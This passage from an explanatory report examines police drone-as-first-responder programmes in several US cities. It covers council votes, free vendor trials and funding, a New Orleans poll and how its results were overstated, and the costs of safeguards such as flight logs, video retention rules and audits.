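The draft also required the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager to approve each use. Maftah counts this as a strength, but three approvals are hard to reconcile with a drone that is supposed to arrive within minutes. The programme could hardly work as DFR unless the officials approved whole categories of calls in advance.

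If the council did not want to reject the proposal, Maftah recommended three stages. The city would first commission an independent study of legal risks, fairness and lifetime costs. It would then run a 12-month pilot limited to violent crime, fires and search and rescue, with an automatic end date. The council would have to set the measures of success by ordinance before the pilot began. This plan would give the council far better evidence than a typical free trial, especially if the pilot had a comparison group.

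### Approvals and refusals elsewhere

Skydio offered Minneapolis a free 75-day drone trial from a fire station in North Minneapolis, but the proposal failed on a 6–6 city council vote on 16 July 2026, according to North News' *Controversial drone pilot program dies after deadlocked city council vote*. Residents filled an overflow room at City Hall. They also submitted 165 pages of written testimony against the plan, sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026) reports.

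On 9 September, St. Paul's council withdrew a request for a $200,000 federal grant to expand the police drone programme, according to MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026). The withdrawal did not end the existing programme, for which the city had already bought three drones.

Other councils have supported police drones. Portland, Maine, voted to buy one for $45,316, and Orlando, Florida, approved a programme after a seven-week trial. The council in Lebanon, Tennessee, gave initial approval to a year-long pilot in March, according to NewsChannel 5's *Lebanon City Council gives initial green light* (2026). Birmingham, Alabama, moved ahead with a programme in November, according to BirminghamWatch's *City Council advances drone program to aid Birmingham Police responses* (2026).

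These votes show that elected officials were willing to approve drones, which is weaker evidence of public support than a vote by residents. San Francisco is the best example of direct public support because Proposition E was a ballot measure. But the measure combined drones with other police powers, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted drones, let alone drone patrols.

### Who pays and how programmes start

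A free trial lets police start using drones before anyone signs a contract. Nashville's review board says that without a contract there may be no competitive bidding, public disclosure or council vote, which a purchase would normally require. Denver's police also began a Skydio trial without consulting the council. Benedict told the Nashville Scene that the trials aren't entirely free, because the city contributes staff time and information.

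For a supplier, a trial is a reasonable bet. At New Orleans's price of $250,000 for a drone and dock, three sets are worth $750,000, and the supplier gets them back. Orlando's trial led to a deal worth $6.83 million over eight years, which the city added to its existing Axon contract. (The annual price that the review board gives, $759,322, would fit nine years better than eight.)

Trials also produce figures that help make the case for a permanent programme. After a two-week trial, the City of Bloomington, Minnesota, reported that a full programme could respond to 89% of urgent calls. This figure estimates how many calls a drone could attend, but it doesn't measure whether the drone would improve the outcomes.

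Other programmes begin with money from outside the police budget, and The Appeal lists wealthy donors, police foundations and federal grants as sources. In Los Angeles, a $2.1 million gift through the city's police foundation helped pay for drones. Romero also pointed to a Trump administration scheme that offers $300 million to cities that invest in "proactive policing" and surveillance technology. Outside money can be good value for a city, but it usually covers the start of a programme, while the costs of salaries, repairs and video storage continue.

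Axon and Flock have the most to gain from those continuing costs. EFF's Beryl Lipton told The Appeal that once a police department starts buying from either company, taxpayers can expect a push for more devices, upgrades and storage. Both companies sell software that lets police search video from drones, body cameras and plate readers together. Each new device makes that software more useful to the police and makes it harder for the city to change supplier. Lipton also described peer pressure among departments, where one city's purchase prompts its neighbours to buy the same product.

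### What residents told pollsters

New Orleans's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, cited a survey when she called the programme's critics "a minority voice". It was probably the New Orleans Crime Coalition's *Annual NOPD Citizens Satisfaction Survey 2026* (2026). Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 800 adults in the city between 26 and 31 January 2026, and the margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points.

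The interviewers read out proposals "to reduce crime in the city" and asked whether people supported or opposed each one. These are the results for the four that concern technology:

| Proposal | Strongly support | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| More use of computer analytics and other technologies to solve crimes | 66% | 88% |
| More "legal use of camera technology to solve crimes" | 50% | 79% |
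| Tracking the colour, make and size of suspects' cars | 50% | 71% |
| Facial recognition to help identify suspects | 52% | 67% |

None of the questions mentions drones. The questions are also worded as if the cameras are legal and police use them to solve crimes, both of which are disputed. Support was 21 points lower for facial recognition than for the vague category of analytics and "other technologies", so support for one technology is a poor predictor of support for another.

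The NOLA Coalition (2023), a local group that backed police drones, had overstated the results of an earlier edition of the poll in the same way. It wrote that residents "overwhelmingly support technologies such as drones", but the two questions it quoted from the 2023 survey were about analytics and cameras.

The 2026 poll suggests why DFR might be popular, since only 19% of residents rated the police excellent or good at responding quickly to emergency calls. Black residents were more likely than white residents to support facial recognition, by 72% to 60%, which complicates the idea that the groups most exposed to surveillance are the most opposed to it.

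The poll had no separate questions about emergencies, patrols and protests, so it cannot show whether people distinguish between them. Council decisions offer some evidence. In Syracuse, New York, officials withdrew a drone proposal four times in 2025. The proposal was controversial partly because police had extended it from emergencies to any call for service. Nashville's council voted by a large majority to restrict DFR to emergencies. Both cases suggest that politicians, at least, accept emergency flights more readily than routine ones.

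A better survey would name drones and ask separately about their use for a robbery in progress, a noise complaint, a routine patrol and a peaceful protest. It could also tell a random half of the sample what the programme would cost or how long police would keep the video, and measure how much their answers differed from the other half's.

### Why hearings and polls disagree

A public hearing attracts people who care enough to attend. Suppose 60% of a city supports drones and 40% opposes them, but opponents are ten times as likely to come to the meeting. The share of opponents in the room would be:

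0.4 × 10 / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1) = 87%

Most of the audience could therefore oppose a programme that most residents support. The crowd in Minneapolis is good evidence that many people objected strongly, but not of what the majority wanted.

MPR News (2026) reports that speakers at a hearing in Minneapolis did not trust the police to limit how they used the drones, and that one brought up Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration enforcement campaign. Opponents also objected to Skydio's ties to the Israeli military and to federal immigration authorities. A single poll question about support would miss such objections, because a resident might welcome a drone at a car crash and still object to the company that supplies it.

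A hearing is better than a poll for finding out which rules might make drones acceptable, though a poll that named drones would give a better estimate of how many people want them.

### Proposed limits and what they would cost

Police objections are mostly about lost uses rather than money:

| Safeguard | Example | Stated or likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote before a trial or purchase | Nashville's new ordinance | Delay, and less freedom to accept free trials |
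| Listed uses only | Nashville; Berkeley's draft | Drake warned of losing crash mapping and crowd protection |
| No patrol flights | Chula Vista, Culver City | Police cannot look for crimes nobody has reported |
| Public flight logs | New Orleans | Staff time to complete the records |
| Short retention | Nashville deletes video that is not evidence after 7 days | Video may be gone before someone complains |
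| Outside audits | Nashville's review board offered to take part | Staff time, and access to sensitive video |
| Penalties for misuse | Romero's proposal in New Orleans | Officers may avoid borderline but useful flights |

Limiting drones to listed uses has the clearest drawback. Drake wrote that without drones the Nashville police would need help from the state highway patrol and federal agencies, especially at large downtown events. Federal help could worry the same residents who fear that drone video will reach immigration authorities. The exception for missing people shows that a council can address a specific objection and still keep the limit. NewsChannel 5 reported that during the trial, police used a drone to watch a house until officers arrived and found a missing five-month-old boy. The amended ordinance might well allow that flight.

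Public logs should be among the cheapest safeguards, because Skydio's software already includes a public dashboard. But Nashville's dashboard left out whether officers went to the call, how it ended and whether police kept the video. The review board asked for these details, and much of this information should already be in dispatch records.

Deleting drone video quickly protects bystanders but can also protect an officer who misuses a drone. Nashville's review board warned that police could delete video before anyone complained about it. If police added flights to the public log after 14 days, as Berkeley's draft allows, but deleted video after seven, as Nashville does, residents might not learn about a flight until a week after its video was deleted. Logging flights within a day and adopting a rule that stops deletion once someone complains would solve most of this problem.

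An audit's independence depends on who carries it out. In Nashville's trial, the same manager approved drone flights, deleted the video and audited the programme. San Francisco's police resisted new controls on access because their own programme manager already handles access. An outside auditor could check a random sample of flights each month, comparing the video with the stated reason for each flight. Checking 50 flights at ten minutes each would take about eight hours, which is little time for a programme that makes hundreds of flights a month.
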